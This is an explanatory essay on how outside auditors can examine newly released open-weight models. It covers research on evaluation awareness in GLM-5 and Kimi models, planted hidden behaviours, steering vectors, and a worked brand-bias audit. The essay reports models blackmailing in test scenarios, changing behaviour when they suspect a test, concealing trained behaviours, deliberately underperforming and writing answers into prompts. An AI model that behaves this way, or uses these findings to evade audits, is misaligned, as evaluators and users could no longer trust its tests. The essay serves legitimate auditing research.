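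The UK AI Security Institute wrote vLLM-Lens for the largest open models instead of waiting for existing libraries to support them. The institute has its own engineers and access to a national computing cluster. A consumer group with one technically minded researcher depends much more on the existing libraries.

### GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and other new models

About a month after GLM-5's release, the institute's Model Transparency Team reported signs of evaluation gaming, in which a model behaves differently because it believes it is being tested. The team used scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, including one from Anthropic in which the model has the opportunity to blackmail someone.

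In about 25 percent of its runs of the blackmail scenario, Kimi K2.5 wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It blackmailed about as often in those runs as in the others, so there was no clear sign that it changed its behavior because of the test. In a different test involving a funding email, researchers saw such remarks in only about 7 percent of runs, so the rate depends heavily on the scenario.

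The team measured these remarks in the model's written output, so they didn't need access to its activations. This method misses a model that recognises a test but doesn't mention it. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues used probes to look for recognition inside 15 models, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. The probes distinguished evaluation from ordinary use, and the signal grew with model size. The institute's team had found no comparable gaming in smaller models. A small local model may therefore represent the difference internally without acting on it, and an auditor who reads only its answers would not know.

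The team later tried changing GLM-5's activations. The only source used here is Smith's AI-generated summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, so some details may be wrong. The researchers built a steering vector from the difference between texts about evaluation and texts about deployment, and added it at every layer to suppress the model's awareness of the test. For comparison, they built vectors from unrelated pairs, such as sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf.

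The shelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as the evaluation vector did. GLM-5 typically chose blackmail when pushed towards "bottom shelf". When pushed towards "top shelf", it blackmailed no one and often wrote that it was in an evaluation. The team still thought Anthropic's similar experiments had probably revealed real gaming. But even with full access to the residual stream, an auditor who tested only the evaluation vector could easily have mistaken a general disturbance for a specific effect.

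Other groups have tested new open models without using their internals:

- Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, ran a version of Anthropic's scenarios. Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent for evaluation awareness and GLM-5.1 scored 39 percent, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. DeepSeek V4 Pro remarked in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional, as the South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported.
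- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release. CAISI has since assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2. Such an assessment could easily miss a slant in product advice.

Researchers have also explained some behaviour by changing the task. In the funding-email test, Kimi K2.5 disclosed wrongdoing at a substantial rate, while DeepSeek V3.2 never did. *Why Did My Model Do That?* removed parts of the scenario and measured how often Kimi still disclosed the wrongdoing. Removing the ethical content made the largest difference, but ethics wasn't the motive Kimi cited most often, so asking the model for its reasons would have given a misleading answer.

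*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case where a small change of this kind changed how researchers interpreted a model's behaviour. Kimi K2 Thinking had to improve a prompt that helps an older model solve maths problems. It often wrote the answers to the practice problems into the prompt, which looked like cheating. It stopped when the software made it note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The researchers attributed the original behaviour to poor judgement.

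*Model Incrimination*, which also examined Kimi K2 Thinking, describes reading a model's reasoning and changing its environment as "highly effective". But the researchers couldn't determine whether the model believed its shortcuts went against the user's wishes. They found no good evidence that it did, though confounding factors limited their confidence in this finding. A probe for the user's wishes might have helped, but GLM-5's response to the shelf vector suggests they would have needed many controls.

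These reports came from governments, specialist laboratories and experienced researchers, and most concern models far too large to run on a home computer. They show that outsiders can examine a new open model within weeks, but not that anyone is doing so for the smaller models people run on laptops.

### What access to internals adds

The harm from a support lag depends on how much an auditor would have learned from activations. Sheshadri and colleagues measured this by planting behaviours in models and asking an AI agent to find them. The 14 behaviours included flattery, subtle self-promotion and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each behaviour, 56 models in all, and taught them not to confess.

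The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one other tool in each test. In each run, it investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent had 16 runs per model with each tool. The table gives some of the overall success rates.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
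| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behaviour tester | 30.9% |
| Chosen openings for the model's answers, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Messages the model writes in the user's role, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuation of raw text outside the chat format, with varied prompts | 58.0% |

The three best tools require control over the exact text the model receives, which anyone running an open-weight model has from the first day. None of them reads activations. A second AI model generated the varied prompts, and without this help the tools did no better than ordinary chat, because the agent used them too little or chose poor inputs.

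Tools that use internals helped most with the models that were easiest to audit. The researchers had trained these models on documents describing the behaviour, then on evasive answers so that they would hide it. The agent's success rate rose from 40.2 percent with chat alone to 46.9 percent, averaged over five such tools. For models trained on example conversations instead of documents, the average stayed within a percentage point of the rate for chat alone. When the training also penalised confessions directly, the tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

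Results varied more for individual behaviours. One model gave sceptical answers about AI regulation, but only when users asked about specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. An SAE raised the number to 8 by drawing attention to features about regulation and AI governance. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the text-only tools each raised it to 15.

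Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that use the model's internals helped. But when the agent made the model write messages in the user's role, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the model's training method. A preference for one company's products could also appear only under certain conditions.

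The poor results for SAEs are partly due to the auditing agent. In a model that wrote code to pass specific tests instead of solving the problem, the SAE showed features about competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A human specialist or a stronger agent might have made better use of the same information.

Human auditors have sometimes needed to do more than converse with a model. Sheshadri and colleagues describe two earlier experiments. In one, by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a hidden objective that led a model to exploit its reward system. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors with access only to a model's inputs and outputs couldn't identify the models that deliberately underperformed. If no prompt reveals an ability that a model is hiding, a delay in getting access to its internals is much more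 serious.

It also matters when an auditor records a model's activations. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to keep a secret, such as a particular word, and gave an auditor information from their activations. The auditor consistently did better with this information than with inputs and outputs alone, though attacks through the prompt worked better in one setting. When the auditor asked for the secret directly, the model could refuse without using it, so the activations often contained no trace of it. The consumer researcher should therefore record activations while the model compares products, not while it denies being biased.

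Steering has had similarly mixed results. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, a vector suppressed a planted habit that a model was supposed to show only in evaluations. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the model produced a marker when it detected a test. Adding a line to the system prompt saying the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero, and steering vectors were less effective.

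In all these experiments, researchers planted the behaviours through narrow training, which can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. Such traces would make tools that inspect internals look better than they are. Real behaviours may also be harder to find through conversation, so it is unclear whether a more realistic test would favour inspecting internals or conversation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses the same kind of experiment and notes that its results may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

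### A week-old assistant and its developer's products

Suppose the consumer researcher's new model is a mixture-of-experts assistant with 35 billion parameters, released a week ago by a developer that also sells headphones. Transformers can run the model, but TransformerLens has no adapter and nobody has trained a dictionary for it.

She starts with 200 questions, each comparing two pairs of headphones, one slightly better than the other. She asks every question twice and swaps the brand names the second time. In this invented example, the developer's brand wins 78 percent of the time when its name is on the better pair and 46 percent when it is on the worse one. The average is

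(78 + 46) / 2 = 62 percent

A model that ignored the names would choose the better pair equally often in both rounds, say 78 percent of the time. The developer's brand would then win 78 percent in one round and 22 percent in the other, an average of 50 percent. The excess is 12 percentage points. For 400 independent answers, the standard error is at most

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 2.5 percentage points

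so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The model may still favour the brand only because the brand is famous. To check, she can put the same questions to another company's assistant. If that model also favours the brand by about 12 points, the brand's general reputation is probably responsible. If it favours the brand by only 1 point, the developer's training becomes a more likely cause.

Next she looks for conditions that strengthen the slant. She varies who is asking and how much they want to spend, and has another model generate hundreds more prompts. She makes the assistant write messages in the user's role, since that exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. She can also begin its answer with "I recommend this brand because" and read what follows. The continuation gives her ideas to test, but she shouldn't treat it as a confession, because steering towards honesty made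 some of Sheshadri and colleagues' models admit to faults they didn't have.

She can also use plain hooks on the first day. At 2 bytes per parameter the weights take 70 GB, so she rents two 80 GB GPUs. At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, a full day costs $144. She trains a probe that identifies the developer's brand in the residual stream, and takes its direction v, scaled to length 1. She then removes that direction from each activation x:

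x′ = x − (x · v)v

If x = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), removing v from x leaves (0, 4). Suppose removing the brand direction reduces the slant from 12 points to 3. Before she concludes that the brand information causes the slant, she repeats the test with 20 unrelated directions. If removing those usually changes the slant by about a point, the brand direction has an unusually large effect. If removing many of them also cuts the slant to 3 or 4 points, she can't attribute the drop to the brand information, which is the same difficulty the team that steered GLM-5 had.

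Later releases add to these methods.

| Stage | What she can add | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| First day, text only | Swapped names, varied users and chosen openings | Finding a trigger that none of her prompts contains |
| First day, plain hooks | Probes and changes to the residual stream | Tracing the slant to a particular head or expert |
| After an adapter exists | Comparison of attention heads and router scores under common names | Separating the contributions of individual experts, which she has to recompute |
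| After a dictionary exists | A ranking of the features that are more active in slanted answers | Interpreting unclear features, and finding concepts the dictionary lacks |

The dictionary could save her a long search. If a feature for undecided users is much more active in the slanted answers, she can write new questions from users who know exactly what they want and see whether the slant disappears. She would still confirm the finding through the model's behaviour, as the agent did with the model biased against regulation.

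Finally, she runs the 400 original prompts on the quantised build that people use. This step doesn't require an interpretability library, so she could have done it on the first day.

### How far the claim holds

Auditors can test a new local model's behaviour as soon as it runs, and they can read and change its residual stream as soon as Transformers can load it. The strong claim that auditors cannot inspect the newest local models is therefore false. The reports on GLM-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking came out within about a month of each model's release, while many TransformerLens adapters took much longer.

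The weaker claim, that the delay makes inspection slower, more expensive and less thorough, is reasonable for small groups that want to study a model's internals. Without library support, they have to find the right modules themselves, have no ready-made way to compare attention heads or experts, and must name a concept before they can search for it. The delay would affect a government institute much less because it can write its own tool.

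It is far less certain how many hidden behaviours go undetected as a result. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, varied prompts helped the agent more than any tool for reading internals, and auditors can use such prompts immediately. Lacking the tools would matter most for a model with a hidden behaviour that no prompt brings out, as in Taylor and colleagues' experiment.

A recent local model may also go unexamined because nobody has chosen to audit it. The institute's team and Neo Research chose prominent models that could pose serious risks, and neither studied headphone recommendations. An adapter on release day would make the consumer researcher's work easier, but someone would still have to decide that a 35-billion-parameter shopping assistant was worth auditing.
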